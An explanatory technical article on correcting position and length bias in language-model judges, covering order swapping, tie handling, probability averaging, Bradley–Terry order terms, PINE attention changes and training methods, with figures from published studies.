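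A judge that prints only a verdict still assigns a probability to each possible verdict, and some services return these probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether to combine the probabilities from the two orders before choosing a winner or to choose a verdict in each order and then combine the verdicts. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to write a short explanation and then say which answer was better or call them equal. Combining the probabilities raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 labelled pairs, and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench pairs where the human voters were unanimous.

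They gave half credit for ties, so the low starting figures don't come from counting ties as errors. The judge's two verdicts often conflicted, but when they did, the judge tended to favor the better answer in one order more strongly than it favored the worse answer in the other. Resolving a tie correctly raises the credit for that pair from half to full, so if the whole 16-point gain on RewardBench came from ties, they must have made up roughly a third or more of the pairs.

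Stronger judges gain less from combining probabilities. When the judges had to pick a winner in each order, combining the probabilities raised Llama's score on RewardBench from 68.9% to 74.2%, but GPT-4o's only from 88.4% to 88.6%. After writing an explanation, GPT-4o put nearly all its probability on one verdict, so the probabilities added little information to the verdict. Without an explanation, its probabilities were more spread out and the gain was slightly larger, from 89.7% to 90.5%. An evaluator who plans to average probabilities should therefore check that they aren't all close to 0 or 1. If a service doesn't return probabilities, an evaluator can estimate them by repeating the calls in each order, but this costs much more.

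Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, work out how far averaging probabilities departs from averaging log-odds. In the notation used here, with u = tanh(a/2) and t = tanh(s/2), the result is:

average − ½ = (unbiased probability − ½) × (1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²)

The multiplier is between 0 and 1 whenever both effects are present, so the average always has the right winner but a smaller margin. In the example above, the multiplier is 0.61, which shrinks the margin from 0.122 to 0.075. The smaller margin is harmless if the evaluator only wants to know which answer won.

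The distortion from averaging probabilities matters slightly more in a ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, gaps in strength add up, so if A is 1.0 ahead of B and B is 1.0 ahead of C, A is 2.0 ahead of C. With a slot effect of 1.5, averaging the probabilities and converting back to log-odds gives gaps of 0.62 between A and B, 0.62 between B and C, and 1.37 between A and C. The first two add up to about 1.25, so no set of strengths fits all three gaps. Cai and colleagues point out that the best fit may still be close. When the slot effect is modest, the averaged gaps are much like the true ones scaled down, and the order of the models should rarely change.

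Averaging log-odds avoids the shrinkage but is sensitive to extreme values. Changing a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changes an average of probabilities, but it adds 2.3 to the log-odds. A probability that the service rounds to 1 has infinite log-odds. For a judge that is nearly certain most of the time, averaging probabilities is safer.

Whichever average the evaluator uses, keeping it as a graded preference may be better than converting it into a win. Wang, Zhang and Choi also measured squared error, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. For Llama on RewardBench, the error was 0.240 when they combined verdicts. It rose to 0.265 when they combined probabilities and declared a winner, even though accuracy was much higher. Keeping a graded preference lowered it to between 0.207 and 0.222.

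### What ties do to accuracy

To see how the tie rule affects accuracy, suppose every pair in a test set has a better answer. Let c be the share of pairs the judge gets right in both orders, and r the share on which its verdict changes with the order. It gets the remaining pairs wrong in both orders. A single call in random order has an expected accuracy of c + r/2, because on average it gets half of the order-dependent pairs right. The tie rule scores c if the evaluator counts ties as errors, and c + r/2 if ties earn half credit.

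Suppose the judge is right in both orders on 60 of 100 pairs, wrong in both orders on 20, and changes its verdict with the order on the other 20. One randomly ordered call scores 70% on average. The tie rule scores 60% if ties get no credit and 70% if they get half credit. It can't do better than the single call on such a set, because a tie is never the correct verdict. But the wins it declares are more reliable, because 60 of the 80, or 75%, are right.

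This arithmetic explains most of a puzzling result in Soumik's *Judging the Judges*. The tie rule improved agreement with the labels on MT-Bench and reduced it on LLMBar for all five judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, tie rule | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
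| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

No pair in LLMBar is truly tied, and Soumik counts a tie as correct only if the label is also a tie, so each flip loses half a correct answer on average. GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points therefore implies that it flipped on about 22% of the pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss of 1.5 points implies about 3%. These estimates are rough because they assume that the single-order run was balanced and that the judges rarely declared ties themselves. They are plausible, though, because GPT-4o also lost the largest share of its wins on MT-Bench after swapping, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the smallest.

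Soumik concludes that swapping is harmful on adversarial data and advises against it for high-stakes evaluation. He rejects half credit because real pipelines need a definite verdict. But such pipelines have to break ties somehow, and a coin toss would bring the expected accuracy back to c + r/2. The losses on LLMBar come from marking unresolved ties wrong, and aren't evidence that the second call made the judge worse at recognising the better answer. If anything, a warning that the judge's two verdicts conflict is most useful in high-stakes evaluation, as long as someone can act on it.

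On MT-Bench, people called 97 of the 400 pairs ties. Four of the five judges returned ties on only 3% to 4% of pairs in a single order, and a judge that never returns a tie can match people's verdicts on at most 76% of this set. Counting a flip as a tie gains a full point if people also called the pair a tie, and loses half a point on average if they preferred one answer. It therefore helps when more than a third of the flips fall on pairs that people called ties. Those pairs make up only 24% of the set, so for the rule to help, the judge has to flip on them more than about one and a half times as often as on the others.

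Gemini 2.5 Flash easily met that condition. The tie rule corrected 31 of its verdicts and made 12 correct ones wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, those numbers were 19 and 16. Claude Sonnet 4 already declared ties on 24% of pairs in a single order, so it had less to gain from extra ones. Flash's improvement is statistically significant before correcting for the number of comparisons in the study, but not after. No other judge's improvement is significant even without the correction. Cohen's kappa rose for all five judges, from 0.416 to 0.502 for Flash. Much of this improvement is in predicting when people will see no difference, which is useful for imitating human votes but doesn't show that the judge picks better answers.

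Soumik suggests that a better prompt might reduce ties by making judges flip less often when the answers are swapped. He bases this on Claude, whose ties under the tie rule fell from 33% to 12% when he combined swapping with a rubric and written reasoning. In his table of verdicts, however, GPT-4o had the same number of ties with both prompts, and the two Gemini models and Llama had more with the longer one.

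### Asking the judge to reconcile its explanations

When the two verdicts conflict, the evaluator can show the judge both of its explanations and ask for a final decision instead of recording a tie. Zeng and colleagues tested this on LLMBar in 2023. GPT-4 explained and judged each pair in both orders, and after a conflict it had to choose one answer, either directly or after further reasoning.

They ran the procedure twice, once from each starting order, and reported average accuracy and position consistency. Average accuracy is c + r/2 and consistency is 1 − r, so these two figures also give the share of pairs that GPT-4 got right in both runs and the share it got wrong in both. All four prompts below included the same list of general rules for judging.

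| GPT-4's procedure | Accuracy | Consistent | Right both times | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 83.7% | 91.8% | 80% | 12% |
| Explanation, then verdict | 80.2% | 88.3% | 74% | 14% |
| Both orders, reconciled directly | 83.0% | 96.2% | 81% | 15% |
| Both orders, reconciled with reasoning | 83.0% | 97.5% | 82% | 16% |

Whether reconciling helps depends on the baseline. The fairest one is a single verdict with an explanation, because the procedure also starts from written explanations. Against that baseline, direct reconciliation cut flips by about 8 points, and nearly 7 of those points became consistently right verdicts. Choosing at random would have got only half of them right, so having both explanations did improve GPT-4's verdicts.

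But asking for an explanation had already lowered accuracy. Compared with a bare verdict, reconciliation raised consistency from 91.8% to 96.2% but lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 83.0%, so an evaluator who measured only position consistency would have counted it as a clear success. Flips fell by 4.4 points, while consistently wrong verdicts rose by about two thirds of that amount.

On LLMBar's 100 Natural pairs, reconciling with reasoning gave the same verdict from both starting orders every time, but accuracy was 94%. GPT-4 was therefore wrong in both runs on six pairs, and another swap would not have revealed those errors.

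The final call also has to list the two answers in some order, so reconciliation can have a position bias too, which is one reason some flips remain. Reconciliation also takes longer than averaging, because the judge has to write two explanations before the third call. This may be worth it for a few hundred important comparisons, since the reviewer can read the judge's explanations for each side. For large runs, averaging is simpler and doesn't depend on the judge resolving contradictions between its verdicts.

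People can settle the contradictions instead. Wang and colleagues collected three verdicts in each order and calculated their entropy, which is zero when all six agree and rises as they spread over win, tie and loss. They sent the 20% of pairs with the highest entropy to human annotators. With GPT-4 as the judge, this raised agreement with the human majority from 62.5% to 73.8%. The total cost was $23.10, compared with $30 for having one person annotate every pair.

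Part of that improvement was guaranteed, because the inserted labels appear to come from the same three annotators whose majority defined the correct verdict. Correct verdicts rose from 50 to 59. If all 16 flagged pairs became correct, GPT-4 had been wrong on 9 of them (56%) and on 21 of the 64 pairs that the method didn't flag (33%). Disagreement between orders is therefore a decent guide to which verdicts need checking, but a verdict can still be wrong when the two orders agree.

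### Fitting an order term

When an evaluator is ranking many models, there may be no need to run every pair in both orders. Cai and colleagues add a single term for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that *i* beats *j* = θᵢ − θⱼ + b, if *i* comes first

log-odds that *i* beats *j* = θᵢ − θⱼ − b, if *i* comes second

Here θ is a model's strength according to that judge, and b is the judge's slot effect, which is positive when the judge prefers the first slot. The fitting procedure estimates b together with the strengths, and the evaluator ranks the models by strength alone. Statisticians have used a term like b to analyze paired comparisons for decades. Cai and colleagues apply it to several judges at once, then use a limited number of human comparisons to bring the combined ranking closer to human preferences.

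The data must make it possible to separate b from the models' strengths. Suppose an evaluator always shows a new model's answer first and an old model's answer second, and the new model wins with log-odds of 2.0. The new model could be 2.0 stronger, or 0.5 stronger with a slot effect of 1.5. Adding more models doesn't solve the problem if a new one always comes first, because raising the strength of every new model by 1.5 and lowering b by 1.5 would give the same predictions.

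Three models can be enough, even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose A comes first against B, B comes first against C, and C comes first against A. Adding the three log-odds gives:

(θ_A − θ_B + b) + (θ_B − θ_C + b) + (θ_C − θ_A + b) = 3b

The strengths cancel when the three log-odds are added, leaving 3b. If the observed log-odds are 2.0, 2.0 and 0.5, b is 4.5/3, or 1.5. The judge favoured the first-shown model every time, so its raw verdicts form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Subtracting b from each log-odds removes the cycle and puts A 0.5 ahead of B and B 0.5 ahead of C.

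In general, chains of comparisons must connect all the models, and the data must include either a pair judged in both orders or a loop of comparisons in which the orders don't cancel. To test a loop, the evaluator goes round it once, adding 1 for each comparison if the model reached first was shown first and subtracting 1 if it was shown second. The orders cancel if the total is zero. The loop above totals 3, so its orders don't cancel. When every comparison shows a new model first and an old one second, every loop totals zero.

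Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a usable estimate. For example, if one model wins every comparison, its best-fitting strength is infinite. A more practical approach is to show a good number of pairs in both orders, spread across the models and tasks, and use the order term for the rest.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three sets of human preferences. In one experiment, they took five order-sensitive judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Small 3.2, and kept only 5% of the comparisons in the reverse order. A ranking that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became much worse at predicting held-out human votes, while rankings with an order term remained stable. The rankings with an order term also remained stable when the researchers added eight artificial judges that responded only to position.

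The main weakness is that b is the same for every pair a judge sees, although the judge's slot preference can vary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's preference changed between MT-Bench and DevBench, so one value of b would fit both tasks badly. Fitting a separate b for each task would help with that, but not with differences between pairs on the same task. Vardasbi and colleagues found that the preference can change from pair to pair, in which case b could be close to zero and correct almost nothing. Swapping each pair removes the slot effect even when it varies between tasks or pairs.

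The model also cannot represent ties. An evaluator whose judge often declares ties has to drop them, count each as half a win for each answer, or use a model extended to handle them. Cai and colleagues include better treatment of ties in their list of future work.

### Ties in rankings and training labels

Flips, like ties, can be counted in different ways when calculating win rates. If the judge consistently prefers model X on 40 of 100 questions, consistently prefers Y on 20 and flips on 40, counting each flip as half a win gives X a win rate of 60%, which is also what random ordering would give on average. Dropping the flips gives 67%. A benchmark that drops flips will therefore show larger gaps between models than one that counts them as half a win, even if both use the same judge.

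Dropping pairs whose verdicts differ between the two orders exaggerates the difference between the answers. If the judge's verdicts vary from call to call, the odds that it chooses x in both orders rather than y in both orders are e^(2a), where a is the answer effect, while the unbiased odds for a single verdict are e^a. Keeping only agreed verdicts therefore removes the slot effect but doubles the answer effect. In the example with an answer effect of 0.5, agreed verdicts favour x 73% of the time, although the unbiased probability is 62%.

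The problem is more serious when every pair is close, as when a developer compares two versions of the same model. Suppose the new version is better by 0.5 on every question, the slot effect is 1.5, and the judge always prints its more likely verdict. The judge will then choose the first slot on every call. The tie rule will record only ties, random ordering will produce a win rate of about 50%, and the new version will look no better under either method. Averaging the log-odds or the probabilities would show it ahead on every question. A developer who sees a high share of flips here should get scores or probabilities from the judge before concluding that the versions are equal.

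The same choice arises when verdicts are used as training labels. Many training methods learn from pairs in which one answer is marked as better, so they can't use a tie directly, and the simplest policy is to discard it. This removes verdicts that only reflect the slot, but the pairs that remain are the ones with a large answer effect, which includes the judge's biases. For example, a judge with a slot effect of 1.5 will flip on two answers of equal length whose quality differs by 0.5, so that pair is discarded. But if two answers are equally good and the judge's preference for the longer one is worth 2.0, it won't flip, and the pair stays in the data and trains the model to write longer answers.

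Labelling each pair once in a random order keeps the close pairs, but mislabels about half of those whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped. More data can average out these errors because they are random. If the newer model's answer always came first, the errors would all favour the same model, and a model trained on the labels would learn them as a pattern.

A third option is to keep every pair and use the averaged probability as a graded label, such as 0.575 in favour of x. This keeps the weak preference and gives it little weight, but it doesn't correct for bias from length or formatting. Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test how such labels affect a model trained on them, so their accuracy gains only indirectly support using the labels in training.

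### What the second call costs

Judging in both orders doubles the number of calls, but each comparison can still be cheap. In 2025, Soumik paid about $0.001 for two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash and about $0.015 for two calls to Claude Sonnet 4. The cost matters more in training, where a judge may label hundreds of thousands of pairs.

If the aim is only to estimate a win rate, spending money on new questions is often better than judging the same pairs again in reverse order. Suppose two models are evenly matched, and the judge always repeats its verdict when the order is unchanged but prefers a different answer on 40% of pairs when the order is swapped. With one randomly ordered call on each of 200 questions, the win rate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. A second call on each question in the reverse order reduces it to 2.7, while using those 200 extra calls on new questions reduces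 it to 2.5. For evenly matched models, new questions give a more precise win rate unless the judge changes its preference on more than half of the pairs. However, new questions require new answers from both models, and without any swaps the evaluator would not know how often the judge's preference depends on the order.

An evaluator who needs a reliable verdict on each pair can sometimes skip some of the second calls. If a judge picks the first slot in both orders whenever its verdict depends on the order, an answer that wins from the second slot will also win from the first. Only verdicts for the first slot then need a second call. Suppose such a judge's verdict depends on the order for 20% of pairs, and the winners of the other pairs are split evenly between the slots on the first call. The judge will choose the second slot on 40% of first calls, so the evaluator can skip 40% of the second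 calls and make 1.6 calls per pair instead of 2. The shortcut fails if the judge sometimes favors the second slot instead, so the evaluator needs to run a full swap test on a sample first.

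## Making the judge itself less sensitive to order

Swapping the answers corrects a biased judge's verdicts, but it requires a second call for every pair. Researchers have also tried to change the judge itself so that a single call gives a verdict that doesn't depend on order. Some alter the computation inside the model, while others change the prompt or the training.

### How order enters the computation

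Almost all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token with information from other tokens. Most language models use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on the tokens before it. If answer X comes before answer Y, the model processes X without any information about Y, but processes Y with information about X. Swapping the answers reverses this.

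Position embedding also makes order matter. It encodes each token's position so that attention can account for distance. The most popular kind, rotary position embedding, tends to give less weight to more distant tokens. The judge writes its verdict after both answers, so the second answer is closer to it.

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows from the structure of the transformer that the order of the answers can affect the output only through causal attention and position embedding. Every other operation handles each token separately, so it gives the same result wherever an answer appears.

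It is much less certain which position benefits. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that causal attention favors earlier text and rotary embedding favors nearby text. They had Llama 3 models look for an answer that was in one of 10 or 20 documents, with and without attention between the documents. The results broadly fit the hypothesis, though this task differs from comparing two answers.

Their judging results suggest that what a model has learned also matters. On RewardBench, Qwen-1.5-4B was right 29.5% of the time when the better answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. The much larger Qwen-1.5-110B leaned the other way, with 87.2% and 75.7% respectively. Both are causal transformers from the same family, so this design allows a bias in either direction. Training data may explain the difference. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* suggests that judges acquire such preferences in pretraining,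 when a model learns from large amounts of general text, but this is a conjecture.

### Removing order from the computation

If order enters through two operations, changing both should remove it. Wang and colleagues do this with a method called PINE, which needs no training. For a judge with two answers, it works as follows:

1. Tokens in each answer can attend to the other answer. Within an answer, attention stays causal, because word order matters there.
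2. When the model processes a token in X, PINE numbers the positions as if Y came first and X last. For a token in Y, it does the opposite.
3. The explanation and verdict come after both answers, so their tokens need the answers in some order. PINE calculates how much attention each of these tokens would pay to each answer without position embedding, averages it over the answer's length, and places the answer with the higher average closer.

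The model repeats this in every layer, and none of the steps uses the original order of the answers. The first layer starts from representations of the individual tokens, which don't depend on order either, so neither does its output or that of any later layer. The verdict must therefore be the same after a swap, which makes position consistency 100% by design.

In pilot experiments, Wang and colleagues summed the attention to each answer instead of averaging it as in the third step, and the models' position bias became a length bias. Longer answers have more tokens that receive attention, so summing favors them regardless of their content.

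The guarantee covers only moving a block of text together with any label inside it. If the prompt calls X "Response A" in one run and "Response B" in another, the text itself has changed, and the judge may still prefer one of the names. Swapping the answers and averaging the results cancels such a preference.

Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench and found the largest gains on its reasoning pairs, which cover mathematics and code.

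| Judge | Verdicts that changed with order, before PINE | Accuracy, shuffled order | Accuracy, average of the two fixed orders | Accuracy, PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.6% | 65.3% | 73.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 15.2% | 78.9% | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 26.5% | 59.3% | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| Qwen-1.5-32B | 26.4% | 66.8% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 24.7% | 68.2% | 75.9% | 69.0% |
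| Qwen-1.5-110B | 23.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% | 86.2% |

The paper compares PINE with the shuffled order and reports gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases. The shuffled baseline looks too low. Shuffling puts the better answer first about half the time, so its accuracy should be close to the average of the two fixed orders. Llama-3-70B scored 87.8% with the better answer always first and 80.3% with it always second, but only 78.9% with shuffling, about 5 points below that average. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large on more than a thousand pairs, so something else about the shuffled run probably differed.

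Compared with the average accuracy over the two orders, PINE gains less than 5 points for five of the six judges and loses almost 7 for Qwen-1.5-72B. On the whole of RewardBench, PINE makes both Llama models fully consistent but leaves their accuracy within 0.2 points of that average.

PINE also caused new errors. Some models answered the user's question instead of comparing the two answers, or gave the verdict in the wrong format. On safety questions, they put too much weight on helpfulness. One likely reason is that the models were not trained with this attention pattern.

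PINE takes about twice as long as an ordinary call, or about as long as judging in both orders, although Wang and colleagues had not optimized their code. They compared it with averaging over both orders on two small judges. On the reasoning pairs, PINE scored 73.4% and averaging 69.0% with Llama-3-8B, and 63.0% and 58.2% with Qwen-1.5-7B. On the whole benchmark, PINE led by less than a point with both judges. PINE changes the attention in every layer, so an evaluator needs the model's weights to use it. Commercial services don't usually give access to the weights, so swapping is the practical choice for judges that run on them.

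### Changing what the judge sees

An evaluator who can only edit the prompt can add worked examples. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 three sample judgements, in which the first answer won, the second won, and the two tied. Position consistency on their near-equal pairs rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. But the longer prompt made each call four times as expensive, while a second call with the answers swapped doubles the cost and cancels the slot effect. Zheng and colleagues also warned that higher consistency may not mean higher accuracy and that the examples could introduce new biases, and they kept the prompt without examples as their default.

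Another approach is to put the passages that the judge has to compare closer together. *Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cuts both answers into the same number of segments, chosen so that matching segments cover similar content. The prompt then alternates between the answers, with the first segment of X followed by the first segment of Y, and so on. This raised GPT-4's consistency to as much as 98%. The paper also reports that GPT-3.5 with this method could agree with human evaluators better than GPT-4 without it.

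The alternating prompt contains each answer only once, so it is about as long as an ordinary one. One answer still comes first in every round, so the evaluator has to swap them to find out whether the verdict depends on their order. The method is also less suited to pairs that are hard to align. Two lists of travel tips are easy to align, but the answer "96" can't be split into segments to match a long explanation of how to find a cube's surface area.

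### Training on swapped copies

Developers can train a judge on data in which an answer's position does not predict whether it wins. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) did this for JudgeLM, a family of open judges, with a technique called swap augmentation. If a training example shows answer X first and answer Y second, with target scores of 9 and 7, the swapped version shows Y first, with target scores of 7 and 9. With examples in both orders, each position wins equally often, so favoring one does not help the judge predict the target scores.

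Swap augmentation can't correct a wrong label. If the model that supplied the scores preferred X only because X came first, X still has the higher score in the swapped copy. The judge then learns from this example to prefer the worse answer, although it doesn't learn to prefer the first slot.

Training this way requires no extra computation when the judge is in use, but it doesn't guarantee consistency. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tested JudgeLM-7B and ten other judges on 500 pairs with human labels, first with the preferred answer in the first slot and then in the second. JudgeLM-7B picked the preferred answer in 51.6% of pairs when it came first, but 31.5% of those correct verdicts became wrong after the swap, so it was right in both orders on only about 35% of the pairs. The test didn't include a version of JudgeLM trained without swapped copies, which might have done worse.

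### Rewarding correct verdicts in both orders

Reinforcement learning can target consistency more directly. For each training pair, the judge writes several evaluations, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. *J1* (2025) uses this method to train judges from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The judge receives a further reward for positional consistency only if it is correct in both orders.

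The exact form of such a reward matters a great deal. The table below compares three possible rewards for four simple judges, assuming the longer answer is correct in 70% of training pairs.

| Judge's behavior | Average reward for a correct verdict in one random order | Average reward for the same verdict in both orders | Average reward for a correct verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first slot | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
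| Picks at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Right in both orders on 85% of pairs, picks the first slot on the rest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Swapping two answers doesn't change their length or formatting, so a reward for consistency alone would favor a judge that always picks the longer answer over one that is usually right. Requiring a correct verdict in both orders gives the more accurate judge the higher reward. But always picking the longer answer still gets a reward of 0.70, far more than guessing, so training could reinforce it. Adding pairs in which the longer answer is wrong would reduce this advantage.

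The program also needs a label that marks the correct answer. It can check the result of a calculation, but for a travel blog post the label is somebody's preference. If the people or models that supplied the labels favored long answers, training rewards the judge for favoring them too.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tries to make such shortcuts fail. For most of the biases it covers, the researchers had GPT-4o write additional wrong answers with a tempting feature, such as extra length or a confident tone. For position bias, they changed the order of the answers instead. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on a small number of written evaluations by GPT-4o, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

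They added a misleading feature to test pairs and measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong. Across 12 kinds of bias, this share fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the bias pairs lowered it only to 20.7%. These figures combine position with 11 other biases, so they don't show how much more consistent the judge became when the two answers were swapped.

The improvement is also smaller than it looks, because the measure ignores wrong verdicts that become right. Before training, adding a misleading feature changed the verdict, in either direction, on 29% of pairs. The accuracies after training imply that this share was still about 21%. The trained judge was right on 72.1% of the original pairs but on 77.4% of those with the added feature, which should have made no difference. It seems to have learned to mark down answers that have such features. Rewriting may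 have made some pairs easier, but the judge trained without the bias pairs scored lower on the altered pairs (64.9%) than on the originals (73.1%).

Something similar could happen with position. If all the added position pairs show the wrong answer first, as the test pairs do, the judge could learn to favor the second slot. The test would not detect this, because it counts only verdicts that stop being correct when the wrong answer moves into the first slot.

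Results on general benchmarks better show how useful the training was, because the researchers ran every pair in both orders and counted a verdict only if it was right both times.

| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.3% | 37.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without bias pairs | 80.4% | 53.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with bias pairs | 79.7% | 49.7% |

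Both versions were right in both orders much more often than the original model, but rewarding correct verdicts on ordinary pairs alone did slightly better than adding bias pairs. A developer who mainly wants more reliable verdicts should therefore start with ordinary pairs, and add bias pairs if tests show that particular features still bias the judge. The results above used one bias pair for every four ordinary ones. Using equal numbers lowered the RewardBench score to 75.2%.

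Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, also vary order, length and formatting in the training data. Their method shows the judge a good and a bad evaluation of the same pair and trains it to prefer the good one. The paper describes the bad evaluation as biased, but according to its appendix, the good evaluation simply comes from a stronger judge and the bad one from a weaker judge or the judge being trained. If the stronger judge has a position bias, the judge being trained may learn it.

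The full training raised agreement with human labels on one test set from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the stage meant to reduce bias, agreement was 75.7%, so that stage contributed about one point. Yang and colleagues also report that "consistency" rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, but this measure compares scores for single answers with verdicts on pairs, so it doesn't show the effect of swapping the answers.

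In Yang and colleagues' timings, the 8-billion-parameter version took 16 minutes and 52 seconds to judge 1,000 examples with written reasoning, but only 1 minute and 19 seconds when it gave just the verdict. They describe the loss in performance as marginal. With such a judge, an evaluator could run every pair in both orders without reasoning in less than a sixth of the time that one order takes with it.

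### Does a more consistent judge make better decisions?

Strong judges tend to be more consistent. In the position test with 500 labelled pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini lost fewer than 10% of their correct verdicts when the answers were swapped, and each was right in both orders on about 72% of pairs. No other judge in the test did as well on either measure. These models date from 2025, and both results are probably due to their general ability.

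The relationship is weaker among other judges, and a judge that is less sensitive to order can still be worse overall. Auto-J-13B, an open model trained for judging, lost 15.5% of its correct verdicts after the swap, while Qwen2.5-7B, a general model not trained for judging, lost 30.0%. Yet Qwen was right in both orders on about 60% of pairs, compared with about 52% for Auto-J. Length also misled Auto-J far more. When the researchers made the worse answer longer, Auto-J lost 73.8% of its correct verdicts and Qwen lost 36.2%.

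Making an existing judge consistent can lower its accuracy. On RewardBench's chat pairs, Qwen-1.5-1.8B, the smallest model tested with PINE, was right 49.7% of the time with shuffled answers, no better than guessing, and 30.0% of the time with PINE. PINE removed the influence of position, which had partly hidden the model's consistent preference for the worse answer.

Larger models had the same problem on difficult pairs. RewardBench includes the 134 LLMBar pairs on which SteamSHP was highly consistent but usually wrong. With PINE, Llama-3-70B's accuracy on these pairs fell from 32.8% to 28.7%, and it chose the wrong answer on the rest regardless of order.

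An older method that Wang and colleagues tested for comparison also ignores order completely. It prevents the two answers from attending to each other and gives them the same positions. Llama-3-8B scored 61.7% on RewardBench with this method and 66.7% with PINE, while the unmodified model averaged 66.9% across the two fixed orders. The judge needs to relate the answers to each other to compare them, and this method takes away much of that ability.

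## Controlling for answer length

Swapping the answers doesn't change how long they are, so length bias needs a separate correction, if the judge has it at all.

### How judges respond to extra length

The clearest early evidence that language models favor longer answers comes from the repeated-list test that Zheng and colleagues ran in 2023. They padded each answer with a rephrased copy of its own list, which added no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version for 21 of 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 did so for only 2 (8.7%).

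Soumik's *Judging the Judges* reports 2025 results for padded and truncated answers. A positive padding score means the model prefers the longer answer. The combined strategy uses order swapping with the tie rule, written reasoning, and a rubric.

| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, written reasoning | Padding score, combined strategy | Chose full over truncated answer, plain prompt | Chose full over truncated answer, combined strategy |
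|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Llama strongly preferred padded answers and Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones. Claude's preference could easily be due to chance with only 50 pairs, so it is weak evidence that any judge is biased against longer answers. But the gap between Claude and Llama is too large to be chance, and an evaluator can't assume that every judge favours longer answers.

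The plain-prompt scores may include position bias. The longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 padded pairs, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score +0.36. In the truncated pairs, the full answer seems to have come first every time. The combined strategy removes this problem by using both orders. Llama and the two Gemini models still clearly preferred padding under it, and all five judges still chose the full answer at least 88% of the time, so they recognised completeness as well as favouring length.

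None of the strategies that Soumik tested reduced length bias for every judge. Written reasoning raised the padding score for four of the five judges, and the combined strategy lowered it only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik suggests that longer prompts may lead judges to treat the longer answer as more thorough. The rubric may also contribute, because two of its five criteria are completeness and depth of reasoning.

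Norman and colleagues found much smaller length biases in 2026. All 21 of their judges were below 0.011 on MT-Bench, and 17 were below 0.005. They measured bias differently from Soumik, so the two sets of figures are not on the same scale. MT-Bench also consists of ordinary answers, which often differ in quality, while Soumik's padded pairs differ in little except length. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their single rubric and way of measuring length. An evaluator comparing similar answers should therefore still test the judge on padded pairs.

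### Five ways to control length

An evaluator can act before, during or after judging, and each option has a drawback.

| Control | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Limit length when the answers are written | Tests the models under a restriction that users may not impose |
| Compare only pairs of similar length | Discards data and may leave an unrepresentative set of questions |
| Cut the longer answer | Removes content |
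| Tell the judge to ignore length | May have little effect, or make the judge penalise useful detail |
| Correct the win rate afterwards | Can mistake useful content for length bias |

A length limit works best when length isn't part of what the evaluator wants to measure. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a short story. A judge that couldn't read the story then chose an answer based on their arguments. One method for improving the arguments also made them much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether its higher win rate came from better arguments or from length.

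Khan and colleagues told Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and ran a tournament over 291 questions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, debaters with higher word targets won more often. The researchers interpret this as length bias. But longer arguments have room for more evidence, so the test doesn't show how much of the advantage came from bias.

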